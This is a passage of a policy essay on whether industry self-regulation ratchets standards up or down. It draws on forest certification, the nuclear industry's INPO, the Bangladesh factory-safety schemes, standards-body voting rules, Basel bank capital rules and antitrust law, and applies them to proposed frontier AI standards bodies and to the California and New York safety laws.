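Overdevest and the later study may both be partly right. The two standards cover very similar topics, but while the SFI's requirements for landowners became stricter, they fell further behind the FSC's. On endangered species, the FSC expected landowners to survey their land or assume that vulnerable species were present. The SFI asked for a programme to protect endangered species at known sites, so a landowner who never surveyed would know of fewer sites to protect.

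The FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money than the SFI's, many of which may even have benefited the companies.

The FSC did not relax its rules over these eight years, even though landowners who found it too expensive could move to the SFI and still sell certified wood. The FSC's founders were environmental groups, which had less to lose than a trade association if some landowners left. Rivalry may not explain the SFI's improvement. Both schemes began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, and Judge-Lord and colleagues could not tell whether one was reacting to the other or both to something else.

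The two schemes may also differ less in practice than on paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* says both use accredited outside auditors, and describes the SFI as more flexible and the FSC as having more on-the-ground performance requirements. But *Comparing Certification Standards in the U.S* found that American schemes, as auditors applied them, had similar effects on chemical use and streamside vegetation.

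Government rules may account for some of this similarity. *Differences that 'matter'?* compared the width of the protected strips beside streams and found that most certification standards closely followed government policy. The FSC's standard for British Columbia was the most restrictive. In the American Southeast, the FSC and the SFI both deferred to state guidelines but made them mandatory for their members. This was a gain where the guidelines were optional, but the states still largely decided how strict the private standards would be.

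A scheme can also tighten some rules to disguise the loosening of others. *Inside the Velvet Glove* (2021) examines Towards Sustainable Mining, a Canadian mining industry programme, after outside conditions changed and membership became less valuable to companies. The programme survived by relaxing some of its costly requirements while strengthening others. Anyone who looked only at the strengthened requirements would have concluded that the standard was becoming stricter and missed that some of its requirements were being weakened.

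### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government ones, and that December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had a strong selfish motive, because the public could get its electricity from other sources and one more accident anywhere might therefore close every plant. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main history of the institute, takes its title from this remark.

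The chief executives were in something like the minimum-effort game, but INPO let them see and influence one another's efforts. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gave the fullest description of INPO's methods in 2011, when it considered whether the oil industry should copy them. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were its own permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other companies who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two weeks writing its report. It avoided checklists, which encourage box-ticking.

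INPO then graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president showed all the chief executives each plant's grade at a private meeting, where the head of a company with a 4 had to explain it. In an interview with Rees, one chief executive called the system "management by embarrassment". About 40% of plants received a 1, between 40% and 50% a 2, and most of the others a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

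The companies also face a financial penalty through their industry-owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves. The insurer can see INPO's grades and charges less for plants with good ones. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover if it could not. No company had ever tried this. American law also makes each reactor owner contribute to the cost of a major accident at anyone else's plant, which, as Reddy notes in a blog post on insurance for AI, gives owners another reason to watch one another.

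INPO showed its power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where staff had slept on the job. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about them, so INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters. Its concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order the plant to shut down. A panel of industry executives assembled by INPO later condemned Philadelphia Electric's plan to restart the plant, and in 1988 several of the company's top managers lost their jobs.

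INPO had no legal power to close Peach Bottom, but its criticism carried weight because the regulator, the NRC, did have that power and the two organisations talked to each other. They meet formally four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant.

Secrecy also mattered. INPO at first sent its reports on individual plants to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of these reports and found that the inspectors were softening their criticism, because chief executives feared what a blunt report could do to them. INPO then began to send each report only to the plant's owner. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that INPO's chief executive said discussions became more candid as a result. Critics who want AI companies to publish their audits in full would have to consider that publication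 may make the audits less candid. But INPO's secrecy is safer than it would be elsewhere, because the NRC inspects the same plants and the grades still reach both the insurer and the other chief executives.

### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

In the early 1970s, American nuclear reactors produced less than half of the electricity they could have produced at full power all year. By 2010 they produced almost 91%. Unplanned outages became rarer after Three Mile Island, and the plants with the highest risk of outages beforehand improved the most. INPO's own index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. The gap in outages narrowed because the laggards moved toward the leaders while the leaders kept improving, which is the opposite of downward convergence.

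INPO's share of the credit is much harder to establish. Every American company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care. Taylor and Wolak also list other causes. The NRC changed its oversight, and an industry research body wrote standard safety guidelines. Mergers and management contracts cut the number of operators from 45 in 1995 to about 25, so more plants followed the same procedures. State regulators and electricity markets began to reward companies for keeping reactors running. Even an INPO executive, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), gave most of the credit to power company staff.

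Safety also happened to be profitable. An emergency shutdown costs a company roughly $10 million, so many of INPO's recommendations paid for themselves. Taylor and Wolak warn that this may not always be true, citing wholesale electricity prices in Texas that reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in 2011, when a nuclear plant's running costs were about $15. At those prices, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns almost $3 million an hour, and an owner with doubts about a valve has a strong reason to wait for the price to fall before shutting down to check it.

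Critics have questioned INPO's independence since it was founded. Its founders wanted outsiders on the board, but others argued that the industry would not accept such a board's authority, and industry executives filled the seats instead. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

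INPO's membership may also be about to change. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several companies developing new kinds of reactor were reluctant to join. Of nine in a federal pilot programme, only one belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully because it did not yet know how the regulator would oversee very small reactors. Others said they might join, and INPO was already talking to most of the leading newcomers. But many of these companies have never built a reactor or seen what membership does for reliability. The NRC planned to inspect existing plants less often, partly because the industry's own safety culture is so strong. If the newcomers stay out, an accident at one of their reactors could still damage INPO's members.

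### The Bangladesh Accord and the Alliance

The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed 1,134 people, most of them young women who made clothes for Western brands. An engineer had declared the building unsafe the day before, but factory managers ordered staff back to work. Bangladesh's government had too few inspectors, and some factory owners bribed officials to avoid enforcement.

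H&M, Inditex, Tesco and other mostly European companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a legally binding contract with international trade unions, which also sat on its steering committee. Each brand had to require its suppliers to accept inspections and repairs, and stop buying from any that refused. Unions could take legal action against a brand that broke the contract. Most American companies refused to sign, complaining that the Accord exposed them to unlimited liability. Walmart, Gap and others instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had no union on its board and imposed no comparable liability. A union leader accused Walmart of applying its "discount practices" to factory safety.

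The weaker promise did not produce weaker results, according to figures in *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (Barrett, Baumann-Pauly and Gu, 2018).

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | 220 | 29 |
| Factories under supervision in 2018 | 1,631 | 666 |
| Safety problems fixed | 85% | 88% |
| Factories that had completed all their original repairs | 127 (8%) | 330 (50%) |
| Factories that had completed more than 90% | 699 (43%) | 27 (4%) |
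| Suppliers cut off for failing to make repairs | 96 | 168 |

The Alliance reported a far higher completion rate, but it counted factories that had reached "substantial completion", which may be an easier test. If the two categories do not overlap, as the Alliance's figures imply, 51% of Accord factories and 54% of Alliance factories had completed more than 90% of their repairs, almost the same share. The Alliance also cut off 20% of the factories it had inspected, while the Accord cut off 5%.

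The comparison isn't entirely fair to the Accord, which supervised more than twice as many factories. Some suppliers sold to members of both groups, so the Accord's pressure may have improved some of the Alliance's results. Babylon Garments, for example, made clothes for H&M and Walmart. The Alliance also started after the unions had persuaded Europe's largest brands to sign the stricter Accord. Without that example, the American companies might have offered much less.

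Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, credits the Accord's contract with changing how the brands behaved. By his count, Accord inspectors had found 131,953 serious hazards, and suppliers had corrected 97,235 of them, or 74%. This is lower than the 85% in the table, perhaps because his count includes problems found on later visits. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group that helped create the Accord, later put the share corrected at 89%.

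Factories under the government's own programme give some idea of what would have happened without the brands. Of the 754 it was following up in early 2018, only 21, or 3%, had finished their repairs. The government could threaten to cancel export licences, but few people believed it would give up the foreign currency. The brands could find other suppliers, so their threat to stop buying was believable, and it worked whether or not a union could sue the brands. This may be why the two schemes performed so similarly.

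In both schemes, the brands mainly policed their suppliers, just as American chemical manufacturers were stricter with their distributors than with one another. The Accord's liability clause was unusual because it also bound the brands. It may have mainly affected whether they stayed. Brands could leave when the agreement expired in 2018, but according to an LSE blog post, 193 signed its successor, even as a Bangladeshi court threatened to close the Accord's office in Dhaka.

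### What the factory schemes missed

The schemes reduced deaths. Fires and building collapses in Bangladeshi clothing factories killed more than 500 people between 2005 and 2012. From 2014 to 2017, fewer than 30 people a year died in factory accidents.

Both schemes had gaps in their scope, though. The Accord checked whether a factory had walled off its boiler, but not whether the boiler was safe. In July 2017, a boiler exploded at a factory the Accord supervised and killed 13 workers. The Alliance had begun to inspect boilers that year.

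Subcontracting was a larger gap. Suppliers often pass urgent or low-margin work to smaller factories, sometimes without telling the brand, and neither scheme covered most of these factories. Barrett and colleagues estimated that there might be as many as 3,000 of them. They visited one with 150 workers, whose owner showed them detailed plans for a fire-prevention system. He had obtained the plans to register with a trade association but had installed none of the equipment. A local engineer estimated that fire and electrical repairs would cost $130,000, which the owner said was far more than he could pay.

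The brands also left most of the cost with their suppliers. Repairs cost roughly $250,000 per factory, and the Accord arranged help from brands at only about 100 factories. The price importers paid for men's cotton trousers fell by 13% after the collapse. Suppliers' profit margins fell from 6.6% in 2012 to 6% in 2016.

Workers may have borne some of the cost of stricter safety standards. In *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath compared clothing workers with workers in similar Bangladeshi industries before and after the collapse. Clothing workers gained sick leave and some safety measures, but fewer had written contracts, and within a few years women's hourly wages had fallen significantly. The study covers all the reforms that followed Rana Plaza, so it does not show that the Accord or the Alliance caused the losses. But a safety standard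 can become stricter while employers save money on something it does not cover.

### The conditions for ratcheting up

| Condition | Forest certification | INPO | Accord and Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's failure damages the others | Only slightly | Yes, an accident could close the whole industry | Yes, Rana Plaza embarrassed brands that had never used it |
| People from outside the company inspect | Accredited auditors | INPO staff and rival companies' staff | Engineers working for the schemes |
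| Leaving or failing is costly | A landowner loses the label, but can switch schemes | A company risks its insurance and trouble with the regulator | A factory loses its customers, and an Accord brand can face legal action |
| Buyers demand better | Yes, after campaigns | No, but the insurer does | Yes, after Rana Plaza |
| A strong regulator stands behind the scheme | Partly, since standards follow state rules | Yes | No |

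Outside inspection is the only condition that all three cases plainly meet. Shared damage is not enough by itself. The whole chemical industry suffered after Bhopal, but Responsible Care had no compulsory outside certification until 2005 and never expelled anyone. A regulator seems to matter more when customers can't impose a heavy penalty, as they could in Bangladesh. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

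Taylor and Wolak explain why bankers did not police one another as nuclear companies did. People can replace nuclear power, but governments regard banks as essential and rescue them, so one bank's recklessness does not threaten the others' survival in the same way. Companies' survival therefore depends on one another's conduct only if their industry is dispensable, or if they at least fear that it is.

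The oil spill commission saw further obstacles to copying INPO. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, whereas oil companies keep moving to new sites with new technology and do not want rivals to see their methods. Companies also worried that joint safety rules could bring antitrust claims. But the commission pointed out that nuclear companies had been just as fragmented before the Three Mile Island accident brought them together.

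Few of these conditions hold in the AI industry. Every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, but an article in Lawfare notes that the forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that customers' demands are too weak to make developers invest enough in safety. Insurers are not making up for this, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites press reports that they were retreating from AI cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) says that without outside checks, the minimum level of safety depends on promises that developers write themselves. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is more hopeful, and uses the examples of nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry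 bodies can still do important work on AI safety. These bodies would have more influence if companies lost something by staying out, but xAI sells frontier models without belonging to the forum.

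## Do standard-setting bodies settle on the lowest level their members accept?

If AI companies write safety rules through a shared body, the rules will depend partly on how that body makes decisions. Underdal's law predicts that if a group needs every member's consent, it will do no more than its least willing member accepts. Most standards bodies don't require unanimity, so one reluctant member can't dictate the text, but the body usually can't make that member follow it.

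### How much one objector can do

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards institutes, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The definition, quoted in Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2009), also calls for an effort to hear all sides and reconcile their arguments. A draft international standard then goes to a ballot, with one vote per country. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If thirty participating countries vote, eight can defeat a draft. A single country cannot, but it can slow the work in committee, because the chair has to try to settle its objection first.

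The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the standards the internet runs on, does not hold formal ballots in its working groups. The chair of each group judges whether it has reached "rough consensus", sometimes by asking people to hum. Under the IETF's guidance, chairs should ask whether the group has answered each objection, however many people raise it. Five people who raise an unanswered technical problem can hold up a proposal with a hundred supporters. A group can also go ahead despite a large number of objectors if they keep repeating a point the group has already dealt with.

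A determined objector therefore can't veto an IETF standard but can delay it by raising the point again and then appealing. Farrell and Simcoe cite an account in which the IETF had no effective way to deal with people who blocked progress while still hearing out those with a genuine reason to reopen a decision.

Where a body does count votes, members can bring in more voters. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American states adopted as law, was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and attend its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrict competition. If an AI standards body let companies pack its meetings, they could pass a lax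 rule or shut out a rival.

### Holding out for one's own proposal

Farrell and Simcoe model consensus as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side gives up waiting. Two companies each sponsor a proposal, and only the sponsor knows how good its proposal is. They can't pay each other or combine their proposals. Both prefer either standard to none, but the company whose proposal wins earns more, perhaps because its products already fit it. A company with a better proposal gains more by holding out, so the sponsor of the weaker one gives in first, and the group adopts the better proposal after a delay.

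The delay grows with what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, v, the winner's extra gain divided by the loser's gain. If quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, their formula implies that when a sponsor with quality q gives in, the share of the standard's value left after the wait is (1 − q²)^v.

| What the winner earns | Value lost if the weaker proposal's quality is 0.6 | Average quality chosen, after counting the delay | Average quality from an immediate coin toss |
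|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the loser (v = 0) | None | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Twice as much (v = 1) | 36% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Three times as much (v = 2) | 59% | 0.46 | 0.50 |

When the winner earns three times as much as the loser, the companies would do better to toss a coin at the start. Farrell and Simcoe find that a neutral participant who knows nothing about the proposals but can break a deadlock after a while may improve on both methods. A government deadline could have the same effect if the agency promised to accept any standard the industry had agreed on by then and to choose one itself otherwise.

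Farrell and Simcoe's model gives no reason to expect the lowest standard. But it rests on the assumption that nobody earns anything until the group agrees, which is reasonable for a new kind of plug and much less so for AI safety. A company that can keep selling its models without a safety standard loses little by waiting, and may prefer that there never be one. Stricter members that want some standard must then accept that company's level or go ahead without it. Farrell and Simcoe also warn that their contest rewards willingness to wait, and that small firms often want a standard more than large ones do, so large firms may win with worse proposals.

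Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, measured the delay at the IETF between 1993 and 2003, as companies moved into what had been largely a researchers' forum. He measured their presence with the "suit-to-beard" ratio, his name for the share of a committee's participants who came from the private sector. To separate delay caused by conflict from ordinary slowness, he compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes through the same process but does not endorse, which give companies much less to fight over.

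Simcoe found that each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time taken to agree on a standard. Participation rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight months of extra deliberation. Proposals from academics and non-profits took three to six months longer than others, which he thought suggested that their sponsors were less able or willing to make concessions. He did not find that standards became weaker. In his model, members in conflict hold out for a better proposal even when the improvement isn't worth the delay.

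Eight months is a long time in AI. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to 3.4 of its safety policy in less than five months. A committee that took a year or two to agree on a test for dangerous biological knowledge might publish it after the models it was written for were no longer in use.

Companies also have a stronger incentive to follow internet standards than safety standards. Simcoe notes that bodies like the IETF usually can't enforce their standards, but compatibility standards are self-enforcing because a company that ignores one sells equipment that won't connect to anyone else's. A company that ignores a safety standard still has a working product, and can probably release it sooner.

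### Choosing a lenient certifier

Companies can also choose which body judges them. In Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's 2006 theory, a company picks the friendliest certifier whose approval will still persuade customers. How friendly the certifier can be depends on what customers already think of the company.

Suppose the safeguards on a new AI model are equally likely to score anything from 0 to 10, and neither the company nor its customers know the score before certification. Each certifier approves only models above its own minimum, so the models it approves score, on average, halfway between that minimum and 10. Customers buy if this average, adjusted for how much they trust the company, is at least 7.

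| Company | Adjustment for trust | Average score that approval must signal | Most lenient certifier that will do | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trusted | +2 | 5 | Approves everything | 100% |
| Unknown | 0 | 7 | Requires a 4 | 60% |
| Distrusted | −1 | 8 | Requires a 6 | 40% |

The distrusted company needs the strictest certifier because no other approval would convince anyone. It could also offer customers something, such as compensation if the model leaks their data. If customers value that offer as much as one extra point of quality, the company can use a certifier that requires a 4, and its chance of approval rises to 60%.

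Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the theory against the rules of real standards bodies. Bodies friendlier to sponsors asked them for fewer concessions, as the theory predicts, and companies that chose these bodies tended to have better standards. A famous AI company that hires an easygoing auditor may therefore have good safeguards. But its customers learn nothing from the audit, including whether their trust in the company is misplaced.

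The outcome in the example depends on what customers demand. If they would settle for 5 instead of 7, the unknown company could also use a certifier that approves everything, and the distrusted one could use a certifier that requires only a 2. Customers may insist on a strict certifier for privacy because their own data is at stake. When the risks fall mainly on people other than customers, companies that can choose their certifier will tend to choose a lax one. In forestry, the stricter scheme kept its standards even though landowners were free to use the easier one, partly because campaigners had persuaded large buyers to ask for the stricter label.

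### Bank capital, a shared text that each country applies itself

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision consists of central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions. It sets minimum levels of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. The committee decides by consensus, and its standards have no legal force in a jurisdiction until that jurisdiction writes them into its own rules.

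The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision decides by consensus, yet it agreed on much tougher requirements after the 2008 financial crisis. The best-quality capital of large international banks rose from about 7% of their risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% a decade later. But regulators could punish banks that broke those rules, and the severity of the crisis had just frightened governments.

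From 2012 the committee ran peer assessments, in which regulators from other countries compared a member's rules with the agreed text and published a grade. In December 2014 assessors graded the United States "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades. One reason was that the EU had exempted many derivatives trades with industrial companies and pension funds from a charge for the risk that the other party's finances would deteriorate. Switzerland and China had corrected gaps in their rules during their assessments, but the EU kept its exemption, which saved its companies money. Publishing a grade seems to work well on oversights but much less well on deliberate choices.

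The committee also checked how differently banks interpret the same rules. In 2013 it reported how 32 large banks had used their own models to assess the same hypothetical portfolios. A bank with a capital ratio of 10% could have reported anything from 8% to 12%, depending on its modelling choices. The committee responded in 2017 with a floor, so a bank's models can't cut its measured risk below 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. A similar floor for AI companies would need a test that all of them had to run.

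The clearest case of one regulator slowing down because another did is in the capital rules for the trading book, the assets that banks hold to buy and sell. The Basel Committee finished new rules for it in 2019. American regulators proposed their version in 2023, banks fiercely opposed it, and in 2024 the regulators said they would propose it again. In July 2024 the European Commission postponed the EU's version from January 2025 to January 2026, citing the need for a level playing field with other major markets. In June 2025 it added another year for the same reason. Britain's regulator postponed all its remaining Basel rules to January 2027, saying it wanted more clarity about American plans. It later proposed delaying for another year the part of the trading rules that covers banks' own models.

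The EU had written the equivalent of a competitor clause into law. It let the Commission delay the trading-book rules for up to two years, or soften them temporarily, if other countries' versions differed significantly in content or timing. The Commission used the clause after an identifiable delay by a rival and gave that delay as its reason. This is stronger evidence of following a rival than anything AI companies have done with their own clauses. With a good deal of money at stake, both European regulators moved at the pace of the most important market.

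Even so, this was convergence on only one date in one part of the standard. Canada and Japan kept the trading-book rules they had already put into effect, and the rest of the EU's package started on time in January 2025. The EU's clause also allowed only two years of delay, which the two postponements used up, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses have no such limit.

### The Frontier Model Forum

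The Frontier Model Forum is the AI industry's nearest equivalent to a standards committee. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 it published technical reports on how its members test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, choose safeguards and use outside assessors. The reports compare approaches and recommend some practices, but each company is free to ignore the recommendations.

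In the same year the forum warned of risk creep, the gradual erosion that comparisons with rivals can produce. A body that published only what its least careful member found comfortable would probably have left the warning out. But the warning required nothing of the members. A fixed baseline would have stopped some of them from discounting risks that others had already created, and they have not agreed on one.

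### A testing body for frontier models

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with more power. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. SiliconANGLE explains that FINRA is a non-profit that brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it, and it can fine them or bar them from the business.

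Under Hassabis's plan, the new body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as frontier-class, regardless of where it was made. Developers would at first volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, passing them would become a condition of selling the model in the United States. The body would consult the companies on the early tests but eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also tighten its rules if the danger grew, and coordinate a slowdown.

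With secret tests, companies would no longer judge their own models. The voluntary stage is riskier because a company that expected to fail could skip the review. If enough companies did, the body would have a reason to make the tests easier.

Hassabis said that most of the money would have to come from industry, because the body would need expensive computing power and staff whom companies would otherwise hire. He wanted independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board, but he gave no voting rule or number of seats. If the founding companies had to agree unanimously, the least willing founder would set the level. At FINRA, governors from outside the industry have to outnumber industry governors. FINRA's members also can't threaten to stop paying, since the law requires them to belong.

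Peers' *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who praised the idea. Dario Amodei wanted a stronger body. He favoured a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from the same week that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop a plan for a regulator that would resemble FINRA and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

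Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Two weeks later he signed the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. In Lerner and Tirole's theory, the accord is the friendlier certifier, and companies that prefer it have little reason to submit to a stricter one unless their customers insist.

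Elon Musk suggested instead that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals would have a strong incentive to find faults, so they would probably not be too lenient, but they would also see one another's unreleased products. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who raised a more basic doubt. She said that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

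### What smaller developers fear

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to the Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who writes them and whose interests they protect.

Hassabis's plan partly answers Gomez by exempting models below the frontier, which might well include Cohere's. But the body would decide where the frontier begins and could move it. A small company that caught up would need approval from an organisation funded by its largest competitors, and a 30-day wait would hurt a company with one product more than a company with dozens. Gomez has a commercial interest in light rules, so his complaint doesn't show that the proposed tests would be unfair, but it does show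 why a body with only the leaders on its board would struggle to win over anyone else, even with good tests.

### Antitrust law

Rivals who agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law, whatever their motives. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this risk may deter AI companies from testing safety jointly and sharing information, even when the benefits are clear. American authorities have withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Just Security notes that getting their opinion on a particular plan often takes months.

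The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a technique for breaking through a model's filters restricts nobody's business. An agreement to hold back models until all of them pass a test, or to slow development together, limits what the companies sell, so a court would judge it much more harshly. The agreements that would do most to stop a race are therefore the most exposed to lawsuits.

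Authorities have good reason to be suspicious of technical committees. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on technology that could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. At regular technical meetings, the three carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans the exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine because it revealed the cartel. The group had settled on the lowest level the law allowed by agreeing that no member would do better. Antitrust law can protect careful companies from such a pact, though it can also discourage them from agreeing on a stricter standard.

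A 2004 US law spares registered standards bodies from paying triple damages if they lose an antitrust case, but this protection does not extend to the companies that take part. To qualify, a body must be open, balance different interests and hear appeals. A closed group of three developers would have trouble qualifying.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026), a bill introduced in the Senate on 23 July 2026, would go further on some subjects. It would let AI companies share information and help one another against threats such as foreign theft or weaponisation of their models. They would have to give the Justice Department written notice before acting together, and boycotts and price-fixing would remain illegal. Companies that coordinated on anything outside the listed security risks would be liable, so the bill would not clearly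 protect a shared minimum standard for safeguards, let alone a joint slowdown.

Government supervision can protect an industry's rules from antitrust suits. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that brokers' fixed commissions on the New York Stock Exchange were immune from such suits because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to supervise them. An AI body under a federal agency might make a similar argument, though the Court has not extended that immunity to AI.

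### Where the talks stand

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a shared body when Amodei publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it did not get enough support within the administration.

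The three companies then decided to go ahead alone. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name and a target date of the end of 2026 or early 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The 28 September account describes no enforcement powers, and public reports have not explained how members would vote or share the costs.

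Without federal oversight, the plan resembles FINRA much less than Hassabis's did. Nobody would have to join, no agency would approve the rules, and the companies would lose their best defence against an antitrust suit. Timing may weaken the plan further. The White House accord requires all six signatories to hire an auditor by 31 December, so if the new body opens in 2027, its three founders will have chosen their auditors before it can certify any.

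## Do laws and outside audits hold companies to the stronger reading?

Joining the standards authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning will be voluntary, but large developers are also bound by law. California can already fine them for breaking their own safety frameworks, and New York will be able to from 1 January 2027. The European Union has been able to fine the makers of the most capable models since August 2026. But lawmakers have let companies write most of the rules they must follow.

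### What the three texts require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of model weights and the risks of using models internally.

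The law sets no minimum for any of the ten. A company that sets its thresholds very high, or writes that it consults outsiders when it sees fit, has still described its approach. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project says in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026).

SB 53 settles some questions that the Seoul commitments left open. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk tests and their results no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model, and "deploy" means making the model available to a third party. Under this rule, Google would have struggled to justify releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public three weeks before its model card. It might still have claimed an exemption, because the definition excludes models that outsiders receive mainly for "developing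 or evaluating" them, and Google had said it was gathering feedback.

A company may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule the next day, and publish its justification four weeks later.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* took its final form in March 2026. Its framework covers the same ten topics, but companies must describe "in detail" how they handle them. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, to be funded by the large developers, can also write further rules, so it could require companies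 to publish more information without new legislation.

Lawmakers in California and New York both weakened the penalties in their frontier AI laws. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that the maximum fine in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. New York's original maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold. This brought New York's penalties closer to those of California, the laxer state, though New York kept a higher maximum for repeat violations. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

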